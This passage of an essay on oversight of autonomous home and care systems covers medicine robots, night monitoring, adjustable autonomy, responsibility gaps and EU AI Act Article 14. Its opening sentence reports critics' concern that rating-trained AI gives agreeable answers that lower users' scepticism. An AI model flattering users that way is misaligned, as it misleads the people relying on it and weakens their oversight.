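The last view is that AI will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch it. Critics answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on users' ratings could make matters worse, because users prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. This is a good reply to anyone who treats users' approval as proof of safety. It has less force when a machine's results can be measured independently, as a glucose sensor allows for an insulin pump.

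### Do providers withdraw people?

Premise 4 concerns budgets and rotas, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Finnish home care. *Effect of robot for medication management* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023) compared 64 clients who received a medicine robot with 46 who did not. The clients' average age was 79. Before the robots arrived, staff could visit a client up to five times a day to give tablets. The table shows the number of visits over five weekdays.

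| | Before | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 clients with a robot | 878 | 93 | 66 |
| 46 clients without a robot | 670 | 668 | 668 |

The care organisation had bought 110 of the robots partly to reduce visits, and clients with a robot went from nearly three visits a day to about one a week. Staff could still monitor the robots from a distance. If a client ignored the reminders, the robot locked, and only staff could open it.

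Home care staff are supposed to use their visits to monitor the effects of medicines, for example by measuring blood pressure. In the robot group, they recorded an average of 0.39 minutes of this monitoring before the change, none after one month and 0.18 minutes after two. This drop is weak evidence of a loss of oversight, because staff recorded little monitoring to begin with and almost none in the comparison group. The time sheet also had no place for what they noticed in passing, such as an uneaten dinner. Different workers visited the same client, so they may not have known what was normal for her.

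The drop in visits is too large to be due to chance, even though clients were not randomly assigned to the groups. It is less certain that the change is safe. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues report no harm, but they followed clients for only two months, did not measure medication errors, and excluded people with memory disorders. In Päijät-Häme, another Finnish region, Melkas and colleagues found that the robots were meant to replace one or more visits, though not necessarily all of them.

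Night care is changing in the same way. Care England's *Modernising Night-Time Care* describes six care homes where staff had made nearly 94,000 night checks in three months, which took over 8,000 working hours. After the homes introduced acoustic monitoring, routine room entries fell by 90%. Residents slept better, and providers reported about three-quarters fewer falls. Care England produced the report with a company that promotes the technology, so the figure for falls needs independent confirmation. Still, a resident who falls between hourly visits could wait 50 minutes for a carer to find them, and a microphone may detect the fall sooner. Monitoring can therefore improve even when staff enter rooms less often, provided someone close by responds.

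The person on duty is not usually watching. *To Have One Extra Eye* (2026), a study of a Swedish nursing home, reports that staff carry a mobile device and check on a resident when the system alerts them. It also cites mixed results for night-time systems, some of which were no better than standard care.

Providers have a strong financial motive to replace in-person night care with remote support. In the Scottish Borders, five staff supported about 70 people at night for £594,295 a year, or roughly £8,500 each, according to Midlothian View (2022). A council official reported that a trial had found many of the visits unnecessary. TSA, a trade body for care technology, says that remote support in Glasgow can reduce the cost of a person's night care from £34,237 a year to about £6,000. Its total saving of £2,851,937 is exactly the difference between those two figures multiplied by 101 clients,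 so it looks like a projection rather than audited savings. HDRC Southampton, a research group at the city's council, says the evidence on value for money is still developing.

Providers don't always mean to employ fewer people. The local care partnership in Fife wanted to save some money with an alarm system, but it also planned to send night staff "where they are most needed", Central Fife Times reports. Österholm, Baric and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 Swedish politicians and officials for *Decision makers’ perceptions on implementing welfare technology in Swedish municipal elder care*. The interviewees thought technology should complement qualified staff, not replace them, but one official said that without technology "there simply won't be enough staff in the future". The woman who used to get an evening visit no longer gets one, even if no carer loses a job.

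The staff shortage also weakens the claim that machines cause the withdrawal. If a provider can't recruit anyone for the evening round, it will cancel visits with or without a dispenser, and the woman is better off with one. But a machine can make a temporary gap permanent. Once the rota works without the evening visit, a manager has to find new money to restore it.

There is much less evidence about families. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, one daughter predicted that children who could rely on a robot would slowly forget their mother and visit her less. She was talking about an imagined robot, and the study did not count visits. *Living with a robot at home* suggests the opposite. In a Canadian study, relatives regularly visited residents through telepresence robots, which are video screens on wheels. One relative watched a staff member giving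 care and thanked the staff afterwards. A robot built for contact may well bring families closer, but one that takes over the chores relatives used to visit to do may make them more distant.

Whether cutting staff worsens care depends partly on what those staff did. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, a survey of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes, found fewer ulcers in homes with more staff per resident, but no link between staffing and the use of restraints. Better-run homes may employ more people, so this is only weak evidence that cutting staff causes harm.

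### Can the slide be halted?

A family or provider can intervene at each step, so none of the five premises has to hold. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many ways to intervene, and the table adapts some of them to the flat.

| Step | A way to halt it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer checks less | The company sends an occasional false alert to see whether anyone responds | Someone has to record the misses and act on them |
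| The overseer loses skill | The daughter sorts the tablets by hand one week in eight | She gives up some of the time the dispenser saves |
| The provider withdraws people | The contract guarantees a visit every week | The provider gives up some of its savings |

This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the slide is inevitable. However, every remedy uses up some of the time or money that the machine was meant to save, and the people who would pay for it may not be the ones who benefit. For example, a care company pays for a weekly visit, but the woman suffers most of the harm if nobody comes.

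Workplaces can also adopt safeguards that families can't. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend breaks, shifts and rotating between tasks, but a daughter with no siblings has nobody to share the work with. They also recommend that the overseer not benefit from approving the machine's output, but the daughter does, because each alert she dismisses saves her a drive across town.

Japan has tried to limit the slide through regulation. One type of care home normally needs at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents who require care. A new exception lowers this to 0.9 if the home uses monitoring technology, so ten staff can look after 33 residents instead of 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shortage of 300,000 Elderly Care Workers" Japan Allows Remote Nursing Care Services*. The draft rules, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第 233 回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*,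 require a home to test its new way of working at normal staffing levels for at least three months. A committee that includes front-line staff must consider safety. A summary published by the city of Toyonaka lists further conditions, such as emergency staff who live nearby, regular checks for faulty equipment, and room visits for residents who need them.

These are serious safeguards, and a cut of a tenth is modest. But the care company SOMPO Care had proposed the lower ratio in 2021, according to a paper from Japan's Cabinet Office. By December 2023, officials were already discussing whether to extend the exception to other kinds of home if trials went well. Each extension might be justified by its own trial. Proponents of the slide argument expect this kind of gradual movement, and a regulator can stop it only by setting a minimum staffing level in advance.

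Withdrawal is probably the easiest step to stop. A council can require weekly visits in a contract and check whether they took place, but it can't do the same for attention.

### When the machine is better than its overseer

Another objection accepts that autonomy leads to a loss of oversight but denies that this matters. If a machine makes better decisions than the person supervising it, her interference may do more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. The combination gained 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports, and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

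*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger follow-up by the same research group, found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so a family can't use either average to predict what would happen with a particular device.

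The objection is right for narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. Someone who constantly second-guessed her insulin pump would probably have worse glucose control, though even if she trusted it, she would still need to notice a failed sensor.

Average performance can also hide the errors that matter most. In the grocery example, only one order in 2,000 is dangerous, but these orders account for 96% of the expected loss. A trial of 200 orders would have a 90% chance of including none of them, and whoever ran it might well conclude that the agent works better without the daughter's oversight.

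An overseer who is worse at the task may also have information the machine lacks, as the woman does when she feels dizzy. Some of her interventions express preferences rather than correct errors. If the agent orders the healthiest dinner within her budget and she changes it to sausages, she hasn't made the decision less accurate, because what she eats is her choice.

### When overseers add errors

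Ben Green doubts that people can provide the oversight that its supporters expect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require an official to make the final decision, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information.

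Green finds little evidence that requiring human oversight of automated decisions works. A token human signature is enough to get round a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who have a real choice often choose badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help either, since they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green does mention an exception in Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

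The grocery example shows how easily an overseer can do net harm. At an error rate of 1%, the daughter's checks prevent 18p of ordinary losses per order. Suppose she also cancels 1% of the correct orders by mistake, and each mistake also costs £20. Her mistakes would add almost 20p of losses per order, so her checks would do slightly more harm than good even if they took no time. As the agent improves, more of its orders are correct, so she would cancel more correct orders by mistake.

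Green's work supports part of the slide argument but undermines the obvious response to it, which is to keep a person in the loop. He agrees that people rely too heavily on automated advice, and he would accept that a nominal right to override protects nobody. But if people also override badly when they intervene, keeping them in the loop does not solve the problem. He thinks it can even make matters worse by giving the public a false sense of security, so that agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected. Front-line staff who had little power over the system then take the blame.

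Green's evidence comes mostly from officials predicting what strangers will do, which is harder than many household checks. A judge may never find out whether a defendant she detained would have come back for trial, and it may be months before she finds out whether one she released did. A daughter who cancels the milk by mistake finds out at breakfast. Where feedback is this quick, people have a better chance of learning when to overrule a machine. Green's criticism applies more closely to rare or delayed harms, such as a wrong dose that causes no symptoms for weeks.

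Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before buying it, show by experiment that the planned human oversight works, and publish the results for democratic approval. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without constant overrides, he thinks the agency should improve it or abandon it. A council that wanted to buy 110 dispensers could apply the same standard by running a few for three months, sending false alerts at random times, and publishing how many its staff answered.

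## How much to delegate: adjustable autonomy and when to ask

A council that tested its dispensers in this way would still have to decide which actions to leave to them. Adjustable autonomy lets people change how much a machine decides for different tasks, times or users. The 82-year-old woman's grocery agent might buy milk without asking but need approval for anything over £30, and her daughter could make it ask about every order while her mother recovers from an operation. Each question gives someone a chance to catch a mistake but also takes up that person's time.

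### What people choose

Ball and Callaghan asked people in an online survey how they would run an imagined smart home. They wanted to know who should write the rules that the home follows, such as turning the heating down when everyone is out. An animated video explained four management styles:

- **Full user control:** the user writes every rule by fitting together jigsaw pieces on a screen.
- **Low autonomy:** the user writes the rules, and a software agent suggests some.
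- **High autonomy:** the agent learns the household's habits and drafts rules, which the user accepts, edits or rejects before they take effect.
- **Full agent control:** the agent learns the habits and sets the rules itself.

Over 80% of the 159 respondents rated full user control useful or very useful, compared with around 70% for each of the two semi-autonomous styles and 60% for full agent control. But when they had to pick a style for each of five home systems, full user control came last overall.

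| Home system | Full user control | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Full agent control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13% | 29% | 36% | 20% |
| Heating | 13% | 30% | 39% | 16% |
| Entertainment | 28% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Security | 13% | 29% | 33% | 24% |
| Energy use | 3% | 28% | 39% | 28% |

Ball and Callaghan suspect that the work seemed daunting once people thought about particular systems. But the two sets of answers may not conflict, since people can value being able to write their own rules and seldom want to. Entertainment was the exception, probably because taste changes with mood. Ball and Callaghan also describe a Finnish project that put automatic devices in people's homes. The residents happily delegated lighting and wake-up alarms, but not going to bed, which depends on their mood and what is on television.

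The high-autonomy style takes less of the user's attention than it may seem to, because the user approves a rule once and the home then follows it every day without asking. A user with ten rules makes ten decisions in total, whereas approving each action separately could mean dozens a day.

The respondents were a poor match for the woman in the flat. About 70% had a degree, 70% used a computer for more than 30 hours a week, more than half had some programming experience, and only 3% were 66 or older.

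More recent studies also find that people want partial rather than full automation. *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a representative survey of 1,007 people in Western Europe. They valued the time smart products save, but fear of losing control put people off using them. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) asked 126 people, mostly in Germany, about agents in cars. For most functions, they wanted the agent to make suggestions or wait for approval, but they allowed it more freedom with weather updates and ambient lighting. Opinions varied widely on every function, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

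People who need help at home make similar distinctions. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of furniture that moves by itself, participants often wanted it to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, people with limited arm movement chose a level of automation from 0 to 10. Answers peaked at 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because they wanted to stay independent of technical devices. But they agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

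### When to act, ask or do nothing

Surveys can show which tasks people would hand over, but a machine also needs a rule for when to ask. Horvitz proposed one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), while trying to combine the agents that Maes favoured with the direct controls that Shneiderman defended. His test program, LookOut, ran inside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted an appointment in her calendar. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in the details. If it was moderate, LookOut asked her, and if it was low, LookOut did nothing.

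The rule is to choose the option with the best expected result. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and suppose that getting it right costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

- acting: (1 − p) × the cost of an unwanted action
- doing nothing: p × the cost of a missed action
- asking: the cost of a question

Suppose the grocery agent suspects that the woman will be away next week and considers cancelling her delivery. An unwanted cancellation leaves her without food, which we score as a harm of 9. A missed one wastes some vegetables, a harm of 1, and interrupting her with a question is a harm of 0.2. Let p be the probability that she will be away. Below 20%, doing nothing has the least expected harm because p × 1 is less than 0.2. Above about 98%, cancelling does because 9 × (1 − p) is less than 0.2. In between, the agent should ask. If it is deciding whether to turn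 on the hall light, an unwanted action might have a harm of only 0.5. With the other values unchanged, it should then act without asking when it is more than 60% sure that she wants the light on.

| | Cancelling a delivery | Turning on the hall light |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an unwanted action | 9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a missed action | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a question | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | Below 20% | Below 20% |
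| Ask | 20% to 98% | 20% to 60% |
| Act | Above 98% | Above 60% |

These numbers are invented, and Horvitz expected the penalties to change with the situation. If a question would wake the woman's guest at three in the morning, asking it might carry a penalty of 0.4. The agent should then never ask about the light, and should turn it on if the probability that the woman wants it is above one third.

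When the stakes are high, the rule gives the owner back much of the work of supervising the agent. The agent can cancel deliveries without asking only if it would be wrong less than once in 45 times. If the harm from an unwanted action were rated 90, it would have to be wrong less than once in 450. An agent that handled mostly serious decisions would ask about nearly all of them and save its owner little work.

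The calculation also assumes that the daughter reads the question. If approval fatigue leads her to approve half of the cancellations her mother doesn't want, asking prevents only half the harm. The agent should then ask only when it is between about 85% and 96% sure that the mother wants the cancellation. Below 85%, it should leave the delivery alone, because the daughter might approve a cancellation her mother doesn't want.

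The agent's estimate of its own confidence must also be accurate. If it is right only 90% of the time when its estimate is 99%, it will act without asking at an average penalty of 0.9, when the penalty for asking would have been 0.2. Somebody could test the estimate by reviewing 100 actions the agent took at 99% confidence. If the estimate is accurate, about one of them should have been unwanted. This kind of evidence was easy to collect for LookOut. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from whether the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message. A grocery agent may learn of a mistake only if someone complains, which is difficult for a woman without a login.

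LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves, but few families could say whether they want a threshold of 60% or 98%. Horvitz also studied when to offer help. He found that people took longer to accept it after opening a long email, so LookOut waited longer to offer it after long emails. His paper makes a good case for the rule but doesn't test it, because he did not compare people who had the rule with people who didn't.

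### Oversight at a bearable cost

In *Tariff Agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015) tested a simpler kind of adjustable autonomy in people's homes. Each day, a software agent picked the electricity tariff it predicted would be cheapest the next day. Users could have it text them a suggestion and wait for a "Yes", switch the tariff and tell them, or switch without telling them. Ten people used the agent for two weeks, and then 12 others used an improved version for six. The tariffs were simulated, but each participant had a budget of £30 or £80, from which the researchers deducted the cost of the electricity the participant really used. Participants kept whatever was left.

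In the longer study, the agent predicted the best tariff correctly 65% of the time, while people ended up with the best tariff 61% of the time, so their control did not improve the choices on average. However, they could also tell the agent how much electricity they expected to use, for instance because they were going away or planned to do laundry. They did this 110 times and got the best tariff 85 times (77%). They may have done it mostly on days that were easy to predict, which could explain the higher rate. Still, an overseer may help more by giving a machine information it can't otherwise get than by overruling it.

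In a later trial, *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) tested three thermostat designs in 30 British homes for four weeks, with ten homes per design. With the first, residents chose a temperature for each level of energy prices. The second learned from their adjustments and let them save or undo each change. The third also learned, but kept to a manual setting for an hour before returning to automatic control. Households responded to changing prices and stayed comfortable. The researchers could not tell from the heating data which design worked best, because the weather and insulation also affected how people heated their homes.

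The table compares several ways to keep oversight affordable.

| Method | An example in the flat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible acts | The agent asks before paying for something she can't return | In Tang and colleagues' study, people nearly always examined requests for confirmation, but there were few of them, in one session |
| Undo | The woman can turn the cooker back on | Ten homes used the save-or-undo thermostat, but the trial did not isolate the effect of undo |
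| Limits on spending or force | The agent can spend at most £60 a week | Trials of insulin pumps included dose limits, but only as part of the whole system |
| Rules that users write | No deliveries before ten in the morning | Ten homes set their own temperatures for each price level, again without a separate result |
| Periodic review | The daughter gets a weekly list of purchases | All 22 users of the tariff agent received daily reports at first, and none found them too frequent |
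| Practice at taking over | The daughter sorts the tablets by hand one week in eight | Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice but did not test it |

Most of this evidence is about whether people use and like a control, not whether it helps them catch errors. Limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but a spending limit won't stop the agent from buying a £1 grapefruit, which can interact with some blood-pressure medicines. Undo won't help once the woman has eaten it. Requiring approval for irreversible acts would help only if the agent classified buying the grapefruit as irreversible.

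Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that oversight wears down the overseer, propose further supports. Several could work in a home:

- The daughter writes down her own choice before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't sway her.
- Before she approves something risky, the agent asks what evidence would change her mind.
- The agent shows her the whole week's shopping at once, so that she can judge the items together.
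- Software checks anything that needs no judgement, such as whether an item is on a list of foods to avoid.
- The company tracks how long she spends on each review. If she spends less time but approves just as often, she may have stopped reading.

The paper argues for these supports without testing them, although some come from earlier experiments. It also cites early evidence that people prefer systems without such safeguards against overreliance. Timing the daughter's reviews would be a form of surveillance, and she could get around it by leaving the screen open without reading it. Reviewing the shopping as a batch seems to suit a family best, because it replaces 30 questions with one and nobody has to monitor her.

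### When people in the same home disagree

Adjustable autonomy is harder to arrange when several people live with the same system. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) collects complaints about household AI. One person said the AI no longer worked properly for them because their sister kept changing the settings. Another said it always answered his wife first. An older person did not know why it had helped a grandson with his game instead of giving a medication reminder.

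The last complaint is easy to settle, since medicine should come before a game. The others are harder because both people have a reasonable claim. Chandra and Navneet propose an AI model that weighs everyone's needs, along with a slider that sets its autonomy from 0 to 100%. In one test, set at midnight, a child asked for something playful, one adult wanted to celebrate, another wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted everything switched off. The researchers judged their own model's answers better than its rivals'. Their judgement is weak evidence, particularly because their paper gives the model's fairness score as 90% in one place and 82% in another. A single slider also doesn't let people choose a style for each system separately, which over 80% of Ball and Callaghan's respondents thought would be useful.

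Horvitz's rule shows why averaging people's preferences doesn't work well. Suppose we rate the harm of an unwanted bright light at 0.5 for a teenage boy but 9 for his sister, who finds it overwhelming. The average is 4.75, so the agent should turn on the light without asking only when it is about 96% sure the light is wanted. That is nearly as strict as the sister's own threshold, so the agent asks the boy questions he doesn't want.

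It would be fairer to let each person decide about their own bedroom and to send questions about the living room to the sister, who wants to be asked. In shared rooms, anyone could make the system ask more often, but it could act alone more often only if everyone agreed. This gives the most cautious person a veto, so a father who insisted on approving every heating change and then ignored his phone all day could leave the others cold. Anyone who demands to be asked should have to answer within a few minutes. If they don't, the people in the room should decide.

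### A mother who wants less supervision

The mother and daughter in the flat may disagree about how much the daughter finds out. Suppose the daughter wants an alert whenever her mother has been out of bed for 20 minutes at night. Her mother often reads in the kitchen until 1 a.m. and doesn't want her daughter to know.

They may agree completely about how likely a fall is. If the system can only send an alert or do nothing, it should send one when the probability of a fall exceeds

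cost of an unnecessary alert ÷ (cost of an unnecessary alert + cost of a missed fall)

Suppose a mother and daughter both rate the harm of a missed fall at 100. The daughter rates an unnecessary alert at 1, because she has to make a phone call. Her mother rates it at 25, because she loses her privacy. The daughter would want an alert when a fall was about 1% likely, and her mother only when it was 20% likely. A better sensor would reduce unnecessary alerts, but someone would still have to decide whose threshold to use.

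Asking the mother first, as Sorell and Draper would prefer, would remove much of the conflict. The system could ask her through a speaker in the kitchen whether she was all right, and alert her daughter only if she didn't answer within two minutes. The daughter would learn nothing about ordinary nights, and the alert after a real fall would reach her two minutes later. The spoken check would work badly if the mother took out her hearing aids at night. She might also want a way to tell the system in advance that she was staying up.

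If they still disagree, the mother should decide, as long as she can make her own decisions. Unlike a kitchen fire, a fall puts no neighbour in danger, and her daughter's worry, however reasonable, doesn't entitle her to a record of her mother's nights. The daughter may still refuse to be on call for alerts that she thinks will come too late. They could try the mother's setting for a month and agree beforehand what would make them reconsider, such as a fall that nobody discovered for an hour.

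A family can't assume that an older relative will want more automation as she gets frailer. Ball and Callaghan mention earlier research in which older or infirm people were comfortable giving up control as their abilities declined. But one older participant in Chandra and Navneet's study wanted reminders and still wanted to do things themselves. Another complained that the AI did everything and felt they were losing their routine. These are only two people, and none of these studies followed a real family through a dispute over how much to automate.

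### Do settings drift towards full autonomy?

Critics can object that adjustable settings only postpone the loss of oversight. A busy person raises the system's autonomy one week and never lowers it, and after a few years the system runs without anyone checking its settings.

The tariff trials give this objection some support. Nine of the 22 participants moved from suggestions to automatic switching with a text notification, saying they were busy, travelling or feeling lazy. One of them, Stewart, thought the agent was wrong every other day, but decided correcting it was "more effort than it is worth". But nobody chose the setting that switched tariffs without telling them, and the other 13 stayed with suggestions throughout.

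Defaults may explain some of this, because everyone started on the suggestions-only setting and more than half never changed it. Some participants in the first trial said they would like less frequent reports if they used the agent for longer, so Alan and colleagues added that option in the second trial. All 12 people kept the default of daily reports. If a manufacturer sells a robot that acts alone by default, as 1X claims NEO does, many owners may never choose its level of autonomy.

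The study lasted only six weeks, however, and the participants had money at stake and an agent that was often wrong. With a more accurate agent, some of them might have turned off the messages. Alan and colleagues also cite a study in which people interacted less and less with a learning thermostat and missed chances to save energy. Attention can fade like this without anyone changing a setting. A system that texts someone about every switch is fully autonomous in practice once that person stops reading the texts.

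Designers can decide what a system does when the user doesn't reply. If a system only suggests switching tariffs, the user stays on the current tariff when a text goes unread, whereas a system that switches automatically goes ahead. Without a reply, a system should leave a person's medicine unchanged, but it should send help after a suspected fall.

Autonomy that increases over time isn't always a problem. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) describes household robots that gain autonomy step by step as they learn their users' preferences, though it rules out letting them share data online on their own. Some of Ball and Callaghan's respondents also wanted an agent to earn their trust before gaining more autonomy. Others expected to start with the agent in charge and take over as they grew more confident, so the agent's autonomy would decrease over time.

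One remedy for neglected settings is to make permission expire. The grocery agent could lose its permission to buy alone after three months unless the daughter or her mother renewed it, on a screen that listed what it had bought and what they had sent back. This would take one decision a quarter, though the daughter might approve it without reading the list. If neither renewed it, the agent would go back to asking. Until someone answered, it would order only from a fixed list of basics the mother had chosen, so that her food wouldn't stop arriving because her daughter missed a message.

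## Who answers for an unwatched system: responsibility and law

A medicine dispenser can do a lot of harm if nobody answers its messages, unlike a grocery agent that falls back on a fixed shopping list. If the dispenser does cause harm, people will ask who should have been watching it.

On the evening when the doctor halved the 82-year-old woman's dose, the dispenser released the old tablet anyway. Suppose she swallows it, faints on the way to the bathroom and breaks her hip. Different people may have to take the blame, explain what happened, pay for the harm and make sure it doesn't happen again. For instance, a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody who works there did anything wrong.

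### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator answers for what it does, because they can predict and control its behaviour. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither can predict what it will do, even in principle, so holding them responsible would be unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

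The old tablet isn't a good example of this gap. The dispenser followed a schedule that people had written, and somebody at the care company had arranged for doctors' messages to wait until Wednesday.

Suppose instead that a later model learns when the woman sleeps and adjusts the times of her tablets to match. After a run of late nights, it releases the evening tablet at 11 p.m. and the next one at 6 a.m., because she has an early appointment. The doses are seven hours apart when they should be twelve. Nobody chose those times or could have predicted them.

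The manufacturer could still have predicted that a dispenser free to move doses would sometimes put two too close together, and it could have set a minimum interval. A man who lets his dog loose among sheep is to blame for what follows, even if he can't say which sheep it will chase. People can be responsible for taking a risk they could foresee without being able to predict the particular event, so Matthias's responsibility gap is narrower than it looks.

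Some of the gap in responsibility probably remains where several systems interact. Suppose a grocery agent learns that a woman likes grapefruit juice and orders it, and her pill dispenser gives her a tablet that reacts with it. Each system has done what its maker intended. To prevent the reaction, two companies that have never heard of each other would have had to share information.

### Meaningful human control

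One way to avoid such gaps is to design systems that prevent them. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for this, which they adapted from a philosophical theory of free will. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
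- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system did to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands it.

The dispenser fails on tracking because the doctor's change of mind could not reach it, even though everyone who designed or installed it wanted the woman to take the dose her doctor thought right. For tracing, the table shows what each party could have changed and what they understood.

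| | Could have changed | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Whether she swallowed the tablet | How she felt, but not where the dispenser gets its schedule |
| Her daughter | Whether the dispenser was running | The app, but not the new dose |
| The care company | The schedule, and how soon staff read doctors' messages | The medicines and the schedule |
| The manufacturer | Whether a doctor can pause a dose directly | The software, and the fact that doctors change doses |

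The care company is most to blame, because it knew enough to foresee the error and had the power to prevent it. The manufacturer is next. The daughter is much less to blame than either, even though she could have stopped the machine from her phone.

The tracking condition is too narrow for a home because it covers only the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system, and the woman did neither. A dispenser could work exactly as her daughter intended without responding to the woman's own reasons. For care systems, the condition needs to include the care recipient's reasons too.

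Meaningful human control is also different from oversight. A dispenser that locked itself whenever the surgery changed a prescription would do well on tracking even if nobody was watching it. A daughter who studied every notification would be overseeing the dispenser even if it didn't respond to the doctor's changes.

### The moral crumple zone

A company can appear to satisfy the tracing condition by writing somebody's name on a form. After an accident, people may wrongly hold that person responsible even though they had little control over the automated system, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, relays her comparison with a car, whose crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

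Elish studied several well-known accidents and how the media covered them. According to an Observer column on the blog Memex, the accidents included Three Mile Island and the crash of an Air France airliner. The column adds the case of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

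In the case of the flat, the daughter is the person most likely to be blamed for a failure she had little control over. The app may record that she opened a notification at 8.04 p.m., and the company could use that record as proof that a human was overseeing the dose, even though she could have opened it without knowing about the doctor's call.

Still, the person nearest the machine is sometimes at fault. Investigators said the Uber driver had been looking at a phone. If the daughter had known about the new dose and decided to deal with it after the weekend, blaming her would be fair. A reasonable test is whether she had the knowledge, means, time, skill and standing to intervene, and she lacked the knowledge.

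### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
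- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state

These abilities match monitoring, judgement and intervention quite closely. The last one allows for machines that are dangerous when they just switch off. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation or person using the system) to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

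An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override. This seems the most useful part for a family that rarely checks the system.

Lawyers find that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is vague about what organisations that use AI must do (In Principle, *Human oversight of AI systems*). It is also hard to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether anyone has told the overseer about overtrust. The flat could pass both checks while the daughter was in a meeting with her phone off. An experiment, such as Green's proposed test of an agency's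 overseers before it buys an algorithm, would be much more likely to reveal the problem.

Providers must supply instructions for overseers, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely a person followed them will matter if the system causes harm. Good instructions help an overseer, but a company can also use them afterwards to shift blame onto that person, which is another connection with the crumple zone.

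### Which home systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law governing that product appears in Annex I and requires an outside body to assess the product.

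The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the scope and dates of the rules. AI used only for convenience, automation or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The table gives one interpretation of how the amended rules apply to household and care systems, which no court has confirmed.

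| System | High-risk, with Article 14 applying directly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat | Probably not | Its failure could endanger a frail person, but the product normally needs no outside safety assessment |
| Grocery agent | No | Shopping is not a listed use |
| Cooker switch | Possibly, on a gas cooker | Gas appliances need outside assessment, while electric cookers generally do not |
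| Fall detector | Usually not, if it only alerts a relative | Annex III covers software that dispatches emergency services, and some detectors may be medical devices |
| Robot that infers emotions from a face | Probably | Emotion recognition is a listed use |
| Automated insulin delivery | Yes, if the algorithm counts as AI | It is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Humanoid home robot | Probably not | Machinery now has separate rules |

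These classifications don't match the danger very well. The same software could be high-risk on a gas ring but not on an electric one, although either can burn down the flat. The dispenser falls under Article 14 only if it is a medical device, needs outside assessment, and uses software that infers what to do from its inputs. A dispenser that follows a fixed timetable, like the one that released the old tablet, would not meet the last condition.

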